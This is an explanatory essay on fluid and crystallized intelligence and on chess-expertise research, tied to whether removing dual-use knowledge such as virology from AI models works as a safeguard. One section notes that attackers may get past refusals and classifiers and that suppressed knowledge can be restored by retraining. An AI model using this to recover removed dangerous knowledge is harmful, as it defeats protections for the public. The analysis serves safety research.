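# Stored knowledge and reasoning in expert performance, and what removing knowledge from an AI model can take away

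## Two kinds of intelligence and the argument for removing knowledge

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which a person has little specific prior learning. Crystallized intelligence is what the person has already learned, both knowledge and practised skill. The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the distinction in 1943, and psychologists have since used it to ask whether expertise comes from a large store of knowledge about one field (domain knowledge) or from an unusual ability to reason. The same question now arises in AI safety, where some developers are exploring ways to leave relevant knowledge out of AI models so that they can't give expert help with, for example, a biological weapon. Whether that can work depends in part on how much of expertise is knowledge.

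### Fluid and crystallized ability

Cattell came to the distinction between fluid and crystallized ability while reviewing 44 intelligence tests, which he criticised for relying on verbal material and on their writers' culture. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints his definitions. Fluid ability is a general power to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", where a fundament is anything the mind can compare with something else. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability builds these habits, but once they exist they work without fresh insight.

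Cattell acknowledged that Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who tested patients after brain surgery, had independently stated two thirds of the theory. One of Hebb's patients, R.M., had lost his right temporal lobe at 22 in an operation for epilepsy. At 30 he scored well above average on vocabulary and other language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles, and he failed one non-verbal test completely. Hebb concluded that one ability can be high after a brain injury while another is low, and that a single intelligence score hides the difference.

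A typical test item for fluid intelligence, from the International Cognitive Ability Resource's bank of test questions for researchers, is to find the next letter in the series I J L O S (ICAR, 2017). The gaps between the letters grow by one each time (one step, two, three, four), so the next letter is five steps after S, which is X. Test-takers have to work out the answer rather than recall it from school, although they do need to know the alphabet.

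Crystallized items, by contrast, depend on what a person has already learned. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test in which an examiner reads out a word and the person has to define it. If the word were "frugal", cleverness would not help someone who had never come across it.

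Many problems allow either approach. John Horn, Cattell's student and later collaborator, gave the example of a hospital with 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. The others have two legs, and half of them go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra writes x for the number of one-legged patients, adds two shoes for each of the (100 − x)/2 two-legged patients with shoes, and gets x + (100 − x) = 100. A boy too young for algebra could get the same answer by noticing that half the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so they also average one shoe each.

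The two abilities also age differently: fluid ability declines from early adulthood onwards, while crystallized ability holds steady or grows for decades.

### What the tests measure

To compare scores on different tests, researchers use the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Kievit and colleagues found an average of 58.6 points on their vocabulary test and a standard deviation of 7.9, so a person with about 66 points stood one standard deviation above average, ahead of roughly five people in six if the scores follow a bell curve. A correlation measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) cites a correlation of 0.20 between how much students enjoy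 thinking and how well they do academically. Students one standard deviation above average in enjoyment therefore do, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation better than their peers. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, here 4 per cent.

The evidence for two abilities comes from correlations of this kind. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and it treats each group as a sign of one underlying ability. Cattell applied it to his theory in 1963, and Horn and Cattell followed with a larger set of abilities in 1966. Schneider (2025), in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, re-analysed the 1966 data, from 297 people, with modern methods. Extracting two factors gave him Cattell's original pair, but a standard check on how many factors the data support suggested four, perhaps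 five. Adding a third factor separates speed from the other two, and adding a fourth separates visual processing from fluid reasoning. The two-way division still holds, but as a coarse description of a larger set of abilities.

According to *Crystallized and fluid intelligence* (Ghisletta and Lecerf, 2018), opponents of the theory go further and argue that fluid ability is in practice almost the same as general intelligence, the single factor that all mental tests share, and that crystallized ability then adds little to an account of how people differ. This is a serious objection about differences between people, but it does not settle what any one expert draws on while working. Knowledge that every surgeon has would explain none of the differences among surgeons and could still be indispensable to surgery.

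A more practical difficulty is that tests of crystallized intelligence mostly sample what schools teach, as *Measuring planetary health knowledge* points out, but the structural research it cites distinguishes 34 areas of adult knowledge, from biology to architecture. Vocabulary tests don't cover the openings a chess master knows or the drug doses a nurse knows. So a high crystallized score is weak evidence of expertise in any given field, and studies of experts usually have to measure domain knowledge separately.

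### Investment theory and expertise

Cattell explained the link between the two abilities with what he called investment theory. People invest fluid ability in learning, and crystallized ability is the result. A child who sees relations quickly gets more out of each lesson, and these gains add up over the years. In Scherrer and colleagues' account of the theory, crystallized ability also depends on the opportunity to learn, and time, memory and interest determine where a person invests fluid ability.

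Researchers can check this by testing the same people twice to see whether those who begin with more fluid ability gain more knowledge in between. Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart, and found no significant effect. Most earlier studies of the link did find one, though one study found the reverse, and Scherrer and colleagues call the long-term evidence for the theory largely inconclusive. One school year may also be too short for the effect to appear.

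Kievit and colleagues asked whether the influence also runs the other way. They retested 566 of their participants after about a year and a half and modelled each person's change like this:

change in vocabulary = β × earlier vocabulary + γ × earlier reasoning

Here β is the effect of a person's own starting level (high scorers tend to gain less) and γ is the effect of the other ability. A second equation models change in reasoning the same way. Investment theory needs γ only in the vocabulary equation. The data fitted much better with a positive γ in both, so people with larger vocabularies also went on to gain more in reasoning. The study used one test for each ability and only two occasions, so something it did not model, such as the quality of a person's schooling, might be driving growth in both abilities. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid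 intelligence* disputes a similar conclusion that other researchers drew from 160 Chinese schoolchildren. Still, the link between vocabulary and later gains in reasoning is a reason to doubt that reasoning develops independently of knowledge.

*Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* describes how, after people leave school, their crystallized intelligence comes to depend on the occupation, course of study or hobby they have chosen. At that point it begins to resemble expertise.

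Expert performance means reliably superior results on the representative tasks of a field, a usage that comes mostly from the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues in the 1990s. For a chess player, the task is to choose good moves in positions that come up in real games. For a radiologist, it is to read scans for which someone else has established the diagnosis. Reputation and years of service do not count, since a person can have both and perform no better than a competent colleague. Passing a quiz on the facts of the field does not count either, because if knowing the facts made someone an expert, the claim that expertise is mostly knowledge would be true by definition.

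### Removing knowledge from a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and in the process it learns much of what the text contains. It stores this knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of the knowledge is dual-use. For example, the virology that helps a researcher make a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen. Developers now train models to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen the models' inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that neither safeguard changes what the model knows, and that a determined attacker may find a way past both.

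Developers can target the knowledge itself in three main ways. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training text so the model never learns it, but a developer who wants one version with virology and one without has to train two models. Unlearning changes a model after training so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. Localisation concentrates the knowledge in one part of the weights, which the developer can later delete. In a localisation method that Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio, the model gets an extra group of artificial neurons for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on a virology text, the general weights stay frozen and only the virology group changes. With any of these methods, it matters whether the knowledge ends up absent or only suppressed. A model with suppressed knowledge fails to answer, but the information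 is still in its weights, and a little further training on related text brings it back. If the knowledge is absent, an attacker has to teach the model the subject more or less from the beginning. The model gives wrong answers on a test in either case, so researchers retrain it and measure how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge.

### The removal argument

The case for removal as a safeguard against dangerous expertise rests on three premises:

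1. Expert capability is mostly stored domain knowledge.
2. A developer can remove that store while keeping the rest of the model's abilities.
3. What remains cannot rebuild the store at a practical cost.

If all of them hold, removing the knowledge removes the expertise. They can fail independently, and each failure has a different consequence.

Cattell would have agreed with premise 1, since he held that crystallized abilities determine the peaks of adult performance. A critic can reply that experts earn their reputation on cases for which nobody has a stored answer. A chess game soon reaches a position that neither player has seen before, and the players then have to calculate. A doctor may meet a patient with two diseases whose symptoms mask each other. If experts handle such cases mainly by reasoning, a model that reasons well but has few stored facts could remain dangerous. A defender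 of removal can answer that knowledge need not be the greater part of expertise, as long as expertise collapses without it. Whether expertise is "mostly" knowledge may therefore be the wrong thing to measure. The safeguard requires that removing the knowledge cause a large and lasting drop in performance.

The objection to premise 2 is that bodies of knowledge overlap. How a virus enters a cell, for example, is part of virology, cell biology and any decent account of how vaccines work. Removing a wide range of material therefore makes the model less useful in medicine, but a narrow removal leaves much of the dangerous subject in place. Anthropic lists this as an open problem and allows that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method separates them cleanly. The case of Hebb's patient R.M. gives premise 2 only limited support. It suggests that a brain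 can keep one ability without another, but R.M. had a large vocabulary and did badly on unfamiliar puzzles, whereas removal must leave reasoning intact and take away one body of knowledge. If Kievit and colleagues are right that vocabulary helps reasoning grow, filtering a subject out before training might also weaken a model's reasoning. That is an analogy from adolescents, and only experiments on models can test it.

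A critic can use investment theory to argue against premise 3: if fluid ability built the store of knowledge once, it can build it again. This is rederivation, working out missing knowledge from what one still knows, and Horn's boy does a little of it when he counts the shoes without algebra. But the hospital puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas much expert knowledge depends on facts that the reasoner may not have. For example, the temperature at which a particular compound breaks down has to be measured, so a reasoner who can neither run the experiment nor look up the result can't work it out. The critic will reply that a model in use often can look things up, because its user can paste in documents or let it search the web.

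How much this matters depends on what counts as a "practical cost". Removal can work even if the knowledge is still recoverable, as long as recovering it takes more resources than an attacker has. But it achieves little if the attacker could get the same knowledge more easily elsewhere.

All three premises divide expertise into stored knowledge and reasoning, which may leave out learned methods of reasoning. Horn counted using algebra as the crystallized approach, for example, because people learn algebra in school. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* likewise includes the ability to acquire new knowledge with familiar learning strategies in crystallized intelligence. Experts have a good deal of this procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do something, and often cannot put it into words. An experienced chemist whose reaction has failed, for instance, knows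 what to check first. A language model also learns methods from its training, and not necessarily from the field in which someone later uses them. If a developer filters out every virology paper, the model may still have learned how to track down the cause of a failed procedure from chemistry papers or programmers' discussions of broken code. A quiz on the facts of virology would not detect this ability.

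## What chess masters have stored in memory

Much of what psychologists know about the size and contents of an expert's memory comes from studies of chess players. Elo ratings rank players on a single scale based on their results, so researchers can see how much more players remember at each step up in strength. Class A players, who are strong amateurs, rate between 1800 and 2000, masters between 2200 and 2400, and grandmasters usually above 2500. If expert capability is mostly stored knowledge, which is the first premise of the removal argument, masters should have far more chess knowledge in memory than strong amateurs do, not just better memories in general.

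### From a glance to a move

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot introduced the standard test of chess memory in the 1940s. He showed his subjects a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then had them rebuild it from memory on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), de Groot's grandmaster placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest subject, about as strong as a Class A player, placed barely 50 per cent correctly.

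A middle-game position has about 25 pieces, but short-term memory, which holds what a person currently has in mind, has room for only a handful of items. William Chase and Herbert Simon, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, explained the grandmaster's score with the idea of a chunk, a group of pieces that a player has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. A common chunk is White's castled king, with the king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3. (The letters label the columns from White's left, and the numbers label the rows from White's side.) An experienced player can remember these five pieces as one item, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately.

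In their chunking theory, the player looks at a piece and takes in the pieces around it. The brain sorts this group through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests for which piece stands on which square. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds. If the player has learned a pattern that fits, the tests lead to it, and a label for the pattern goes into short-term memory. The label works like the title of a song, which takes up little room but lets a person recall the words. The player then looks at another piece, and the process repeats until short-term memory is full, at about seven labels. To rebuild the position, the player uses each label in turn to recall its pattern.

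In a game, the same patterns bring moves to mind. Each chunk can serve as the "if" part of a rule whose "then" part is an action, such as attacking the king or putting a knight on a weak square. Some rules are very specific. In certain positions of the French Defence, a common opening, masters see at once that White's bishop can take the pawn on h7 with check. The player then pictures the board after the move and recognises new patterns, which bring further moves to mind.

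### Chase and Simon's experiment

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a Class A player and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it. Some positions came from real games, and others were random, made by scattering the pieces of a real position over the board. The master did far better than the others on real positions but had no advantage on random ones, so a good general memory could not explain his score. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, later read the random scores off the published graph and found that the master's was the lowest.

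Chase and Simon used the pauses between placing pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. When players copied a position that stayed in view, the pieces they set down after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart. Chase and Simon therefore treated any longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new chunk. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were much more likely than chance to be neighbours, to defend each other or to be of the same type. After longer pauses, these relations occurred at rates much closer to chance. The table gives the results for middle-game positions, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

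| Player | Correct pieces, real positions | Correct pieces, random positions | Chunks per attempt | Pieces per chunk | Chunks × pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 2 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 19.3 |
| Class A | about 8 | about 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 3 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 10.1 |

The products are higher than the numbers of correct pieces, presumably because players also put pieces on wrong squares. The master had about 1.3 times as many pieces per chunk as the beginner and about 1.5 times as many chunks, so more of his advantage came from the number of chunks than from their size. This is awkward for the theory, because if everyone's short-term memory holds about the same number of labels, the master should have had larger chunks but not more of them. Chase and Simon had not expected this. They suggested that he might be linking chunks together, or working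 out part of the position from his general knowledge of what such positions look like. De Groot had found that people could get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right just by setting up an average master position.

The master's 16 pieces were also well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters and grandmasters typically replaced. Chase and Simon attributed this to their choice of positions, several of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions the master placed 81 per cent correctly, the Class A player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. The master recognised four of these nine from games he knew, but he scored only slightly higher on those (83 per cent) than on the rest (79 per cent), so he was not relying on memory of whole games. Most of his chunks were formations found in thousands of games. Of the 77 that Chase and Simon could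 identify, 60 were chains of pawns, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

The study had only three players, which is very few for a theory of expertise. Gobet and Simon (1998) describe it in *Expert Chess Memory* as little more than exploratory, and add that its master was not playing much at the time. But other researchers have found similar groups without timing anyone's pauses. When one team asked players to draw boundaries around the groups they saw on a diagram, masters' groups averaged 3.6 pieces and weaker club players' groups averaged 2.7. In another experiment, players who heard a position read out piece by piece remembered more when the reader kept the pieces of each chunk together than when the reader went column by column.

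### Estimating the number of chunks

Because no one can count a master's chunks directly, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program, MAPP, that learned patterns of pieces and was then tested on the same recall task as the players. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, MAPP selected one piece, tried to recognise the cluster around it, stored a label and moved on to another piece, up to a limit of seven labels. It did better than Class A players but worse than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its scores and estimated that a grandmaster has stored between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Later writers usually give the figure as 50,000, which is roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows.

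The theory assumes that a player takes about eight seconds to learn a new chunk. At that rate, learning 50,000 chunks would take only about 111 hours, but Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours. Players must therefore spend most of their training on something other than first memorising patterns, such as seeing them often enough to retain them and learning what to do when they appear.

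The estimate is so wide partly because recall rises ever more slowly as the store grows. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, measured this with CHREST, a later program of the same family. They gave it thousands of grandmaster positions to learn from and tested it repeatedly as its memory grew to 70,000 patterns. The scores closely followed the formula

percentage recalled = a + b × log(number of patterns)

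where a and b are constants. With a logarithm, every doubling of the store adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 patterns helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. A small error in a master's recall score therefore turns into a large error in the estimated number of chunks.

The other source of disagreement is what counts as one chunk. Dennis Holding, a psychologist who criticised the theory in the 1980s, argued that 2,500 chunks might be enough. A player who stores only how the pieces relate to one another, such as a pawn defending a bishop, needs just one chunk for that formation anywhere on the board and in either colour, whereas a player who also stores the squares needs a separate chunk for each place the formation occurs.

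Gobet and Simon tested this with mirror images. They showed 25 players some positions unchanged, some with White's and Black's formations exchanged, some with left and right reversed, and some with both changes. A mirror image keeps every attack and defence intact, so on the extreme form of Holding's view it should make no difference. Exchanging the two sides made no reliable difference, but reversing left and right lowered masters' scores from 77.3 to 62.9 per cent, those of the class just below them from 49.7 to 38.6, and those of Class A players from 34.5 to 27.5. This is probably because real positions are lopsided. In a database of 10,500 games, more than 80 per cent of kings stood on the right-hand side of the board (from White's viewpoint) after 20 moves, and the reversal moves them to a part of the board where kings are rare.

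Players at every level lost about a fifth of their correct pieces. Patterns that happen to occur on both sides of the board are enough to explain how they recalled the other four fifths, without chunks of the kind Holding had in mind, which work anywhere on the board. CHREST stored only chunks with fixed squares, and it lost 11.4 percentage points on average, close to the human players' 10.3.

The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma reached a similar conclusion with a different method. When he swapped two quarters of a board, his subjects remembered the pieces in the moved quarters even less well than pieces in random positions. When he built a board from quarters of four different games, each in its usual place, they remembered it about as well as a real position.

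These experiments support the figure of 50,000 only indirectly. They undermine Holding's reason for a much smaller number, but they do not measure the number itself. Gobet and Simon also accept that masters have some general concepts, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Still, much of what a master has stored seems to be tied to particular squares on the board.

### From chunks to templates

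Some of Holding's other criticisms fared better. If a player keeps a position only as labels in short-term memory, a short unrelated task before rebuilding it should erase most of it, and a second position should displace the first. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* reviews the research and finds that masters lose little to an intervening task and can recall several boards seen one after another. One master worked his way up to recalling nine boards, with as many as 160 pieces correct.

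The original chunk sizes also can't account for the 23 or 24 pieces that de Groot's best players replaced, since seven labels at 2.5 pieces each make only 17 or 18. The chunks may have seemed small partly because Chase and Simon's players picked up real pieces, often several at once, and a hand can hold only so many. When Gobet and Simon had players place pieces on a screen with a mouse, a master's largest chunk in a real position averaged about 11 pieces. *Chunks in expert memory* compares the two methods and reports chunks of up to 15 pieces for masters at the computer. In most cases the players replaced no more than three chunks, so the original theory had overestimated the number of chunks and underestimated their size.

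Gobet and Simon's revision, template theory, keeps the small chunks but adds larger structures called templates, which develop from the chunks a player meets most often. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typically from a familiar opening, and slots for whatever varies from game to game. When a master sees a position, they recognise a few chunks, which call up the template for that type of position. The master then corrects any standard pieces that don't match and fills the slots. If the core has 12 pieces and the slots take three chunks of four, the template covers 24 pieces, about as many as de Groot's best subjects recalled.

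A player can fill a slot in seconds but may need hours of study to build the template that contains it. Gobet and Simon suppose that masters have several thousand templates, that players a class lower have them only for openings they often play, and that Class A players have few. Because the slots are part of long-term memory, a new task does not erase their contents, and the player can store a second board in a different template. Memory performers use the same principle when they attach a list of digits to a structure they learned beforehand.

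The theory may also explain an odd result from the mirror-image experiment. On unchanged positions, players in the class just below master put an average of 7.8 pieces on wrong squares, about twice as many as either the masters (3.9) or the Class A players (3.2). Gobet and Simon suggest that these players recognise the type of position but lack the slots to correct the details, so they fill in standard pieces that aren't there. But they offered this explanation after seeing the data. The same experiment also tested their prediction that the largest chunks would be bigger in unchanged positions than in mirrored ones. The result was in the predicted direction but weak.

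### The small advantage on random positions

Chess masters recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although for twenty years textbooks repeated Chase and Simon's finding that masters lose their whole advantage on such positions. Gobet and Simon gathered 13 experiments with viewing times of up to ten seconds, and the strongest group had done better than the weakest in every one except Chase and Simon's own. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand tries. Most of the experiments had missed the effect because it is small and they tested few players. A player rated 400 Elo points higher recalls roughly one more piece on random positions, compared with about five more on real positions.

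That one piece matters because high-level schemas don't explain it. Many psychologists had explained expert memory by these schemas, which are general descriptions such as "an Italian opening with pressure on the white squares". No such description fits pieces scattered at random. But a few of the pieces will form a familiar small pattern by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. CHREST behaved in the same way, and its recall of random positions rose slowly to about 23 per cent as it learned more patterns from real games.

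There are other possible explanations. Masters might guess more, but then they should also put more pieces on the wrong squares than weaker players do, and Gobet and Simon found no sign of this. Masters might also know the board better, and Saariluoma found that they are better than novices at telling a square's colour from its name. Gobet and Simon accept this as a further cause but count it as a form of chunking, in which players learn groups of squares as well as groups of pieces. This stretches the term "chunking" somewhat, but knowledge of the board is still stored knowledge of chess.

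A rival theory proposed that experts do better the more the material follows rules they have learned. The usual way of scrambling a chessboard preserves one such rule, because it keeps a normal set of pieces. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters therefore randomised both the choice of pieces and their squares. The stronger players among their 36 subjects still remembered more than the weaker ones.

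Experts' advantage in recalling random material extends beyond chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 groups totalling 903 people, including programmers who studied shuffled lines of code and musicians who studied shuffled notes. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.29, which means expertise accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in recall. In a wider set that included experiments without full statistics, experts recalled more in 49 of 55 experiments.

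The correlation was 0.69 in music, 0.42 in games and 0.36 in programming, but it was not statistically significant in sport or the remaining fields. Sala and Gobet think the correlation in music is high because the material was hardly random. One set of experiments used five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, so familiar sequences could easily appear by chance.

All this is good evidence that experts have small patterns in memory, and schemas alone cannot explain it, but it doesn't show that schemas are unimportant. A player rated 400 Elo points higher recalls five more pieces from a real position but only about one more from a random one. The other four might depend on chunks, templates or a general understanding of the position. Saariluoma's composite boards are more informative because they made no sense as games, yet players remembered them almost as well as real positions.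 Patterns no bigger than a quarter of the board can therefore account for most of what players recall in this test.

### Patterns or meaning

Some critics object that chunking theory leaves out what a position means. In a 2007 blog post listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, Alexandre Linhares called *Perception in Chess* "a scientific blunder". Linhares and Freitas developed the criticism in a 2010 article, arguing that chess is a game of abstractions, such as pressure and tightness of defence, so chunks must contain information about meaning. In their view, a master who recognises a position is recognising an earlier experience, which may have looked quite different on the board.

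The 1973 data are compatible with this objection. The relations that Chase and Simon counted (attack, defence, nearness, colour and type of piece) are ones that a beginner can see too. In the memory test, the frequencies of the different combinations correlated at 0.95 between the master and the beginner, so this measure largely missed anything more the master saw. Chase and Simon found a hint of it when they looked at his chunks separately. In 11 of the 18 strong attacks they identified in the positions, he had grouped attacking pieces together, often pieces that converged on the enemy king from different parts of the board.

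In a study that Gobet and Simon review, players could ask questions about a position before they saw it. Strong players asked about plans and how the game had gone so far, while novices asked where single pieces stood. When masters describe a position they have just seen, they often name the opening or the main plan and almost never mention clusters of pieces. Gobet and de Groot suggest that masters either find the clusters too obvious to notice or have no words for them. If either is right, asking masters is a poor way to test for chunks.

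In 2011, Lane and Gobet replied to Linhares and Freitas, defending the chunking account and denying that it leaves out meaning. Gobet and Simon had already described templates in 1998 as linked to plans, moves, and strategic and tactical concepts. On this account, a master first recognises particular pieces on particular squares and then retrieves what they mean. This answers the objection for template theory, but less well for the 1973 experiment, which measured only the patterns. The results with mirrored and composite boards support the view that recognition starts from specific patterns. Those experiments did not test whether a master can connect two positions that look different but call for the same plan, the ability Linhares and Freitas consider central. The dispute has limited bearing on the first premise of the removal argument, because both sides explain the master's advantage by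 what the master has learned from earlier games.

### Remembering a position and choosing a move

A more serious limit is that the recall task does not involve playing chess. MAPP could remember positions better than Class A players, but it simulated only the memory part of the theory and did not choose moves. The theory's claim about playing strength depends on the link between a pattern and a good move, which recall scores do not measure. Holding doubted that this link could explain much of playing strength, because most of the chunks that Chase and Simon found consist largely of pawns and, he argued, pawn formations suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon reply that chess players have written whole books about what to do in particular pawn formations, including where the other pieces belong.

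In 1982 Holding and Robert Reynolds showed semi-random positions for a few seconds to players rated from about 1000 to 2200, tested their recall, and then had them look for the best move. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker ones, but they were better at finding a good move. Something other than recognising the position in front of them evidently helped them, and Holding took it to be their ability to look ahead. Gobet and Simon object that players go on recognising patterns in the positions they imagine several moves later, and that a memory test on the starting position can't detect this. If they are right, the recall experiments in favour of chunking also miss what players recognise while calculating, because they test only recognition of the position on the board.

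## How much of chess skill is calculation

A chess player choosing a move has to judge what kind of position is on the board and calculate what will happen after each plausible move. Psychologists call this calculation search. Researchers agree that strong players both recognise patterns and search, but disagree about which separates a master from a strong amateur. If masters win mainly because they calculate better, their stored patterns matter less than the memory experiments suggest, and the first premise of the removal argument is weaker.

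### Two accounts of how masters choose moves

Chase and Simon argued that masters examine only the few moves that familiar patterns suggest, which usually keeps the search under a hundred positions. Their theory therefore doesn't predict that masters search much more than weaker players do.

Holding's rival theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), does predict this. In his view, masters search more and better, judge the positions at the end of each line more accurately, and know more. Evaluation matters because calculation has to stop somewhere. A player who sees that giving up a knight leads to an endgame with three extra pawns still has to judge whether that endgame is winning. The knowledge in SEEK is mostly general, such as common themes and principles for when to stop calculating, and Holding thought players could use it without recognising chunks. Gobet objects that Holding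 described the theory only in words, too loosely for anyone to build a working program from it, and that no one had tested it systematically. But the theory's claim about search is easy to test separately.

Stronger players should examine more positions and look further ahead if a master's advantage comes from search. If it comes from recognition, they should consider fewer different first moves, switch between them less often and start calculating sooner.

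### How far ahead players look

In the 1940s de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. He compared five world-class grandmasters with five players who would now rate roughly 2000 to 2200. On average the grandmasters examined 35 positions and the weaker players 31. The longest lines averaged 6.8 ply for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the weaker players, where a ply is one move by one side. Yet the grandmasters chose far better moves and took less time. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, say these results contradict the popular belief that the best players think furthest ahead. De Groot attributed the difference to perception. He remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

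Holding replied that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference. Each group had only five players, and the number of positions they examined varied widely (the standard deviations were about 24 and 18), so the study could have missed even a large difference. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, therefore analysed a larger experiment with 48 Swiss players and one of de Groot's positions. The players had up to 30 minutes, and their moves earned from 0 points (a losing move) to 5 (the winning move).

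| Players | Number | Move quality | Minutes | Positions examined | Average depth (ply) | Different first moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 5 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 35 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| De Groot's weaker players | 5 | 2.6 | 12.8 | 31 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Swiss masters (2200–2450) | 12 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 58 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Swiss players at 2000–2200 | 12 | 3.3 | 14.9 | 58 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Swiss Class A (1800–2000) | 12 | 2.3 | 18.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
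| Swiss Class B (1600–1800) | 12 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 34 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The Swiss masters examined about as many positions as the Class A players but considered half as many first moves, so they examined about twice as many positions per move. They also began calculating after about one minute, while Class B players took four. Recognition theories predict both results. But average search depth also rose with skill, by about 0.6 ply for every 200 Elo points. Neil Charness had found a similar increase of 0.5 ply in 1981. This supports Holding's view, although the effect is small for players so far apart in strength.

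Gobet then checked how much of the advantage the search measures could explain. Elo rating accounted for 29.2 per cent of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 17.6 per cent after he removed the effects of search depth and number of positions. Stronger players evidently had some other advantage. Gobet thinks it probably includes pattern recognition, but he didn't measure that directly, and the result would be the same if stronger players calculated more accurately.

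Counting positions can also be misleading, because a lack of knowledge can make a player calculate further. The longest line in the Swiss experiment, 23 ply, came from a Class A player, and no master went beyond 14. A player who could evaluate the resulting positions needed to look no more than nine ply ahead to see that White was winning. The Class A player apparently could not evaluate them, so he kept going until he reached an endgame simple enough for him to judge. According to Gobet, knowledge makes deep calculation easier by suggesting moves, but also less necessary by supplying evaluations.

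When Saariluoma gave chess players ten minutes for tactical positions, those rated about 2200 examined 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves. But an international master (the title below grandmaster) and a grandmaster averaged only 23 positions and 3.6 moves. The strongest players may have searched less because they didn't need to search as much.

Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used harder, more complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper, faster and more widely than weaker ones. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. They concluded that those studies had vastly underestimated how much experts can search. When the same players had at most ten seconds to choose a move, they behaved as recognition theories predict. Good players seem to adapt their method to the position and the time available.

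In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players and two positions. The 11 grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the 11 weaker players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in earlier studies. The results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions. De Groot's finding that players of different strengths search to similar depths may therefore hold for many positions, but it doesn't show how far a grandmaster can calculate when a position requires it.

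### The argument from speed

Another way to separate recognition from search is to take away the time for search. The argument runs as follows:

1. Search takes time, so players who have to move quickly can do little of it.
2. Differences in skill largely survive when players have to move quickly.
3. Most of the difference in skill therefore comes from recognition.

Some of the evidence for the second step comes from Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight opponents at once. He had to divide his time among the boards, while each opponent had only one game. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that when he faced about half a dozen grandmasters, he performed only slightly below his tournament rating. They concluded that recognition plays a much larger part than looking ahead at this level.

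Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, dispute that the loss of about 100 Elo points was slight. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent, and The Independent's *Games* column gives roughly 75 per cent for a gap of 200. Losing 100 points would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth at the time of the matches, and to about sixtieth by 2007. The estimate is also uncertain. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, added four more matches and reported a median performance of 2682. The middle half of the results spanned about 200 points, twice the disputed loss.

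Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, analysed three samples of blitz tournaments, in which players had five minutes for a whole game, less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

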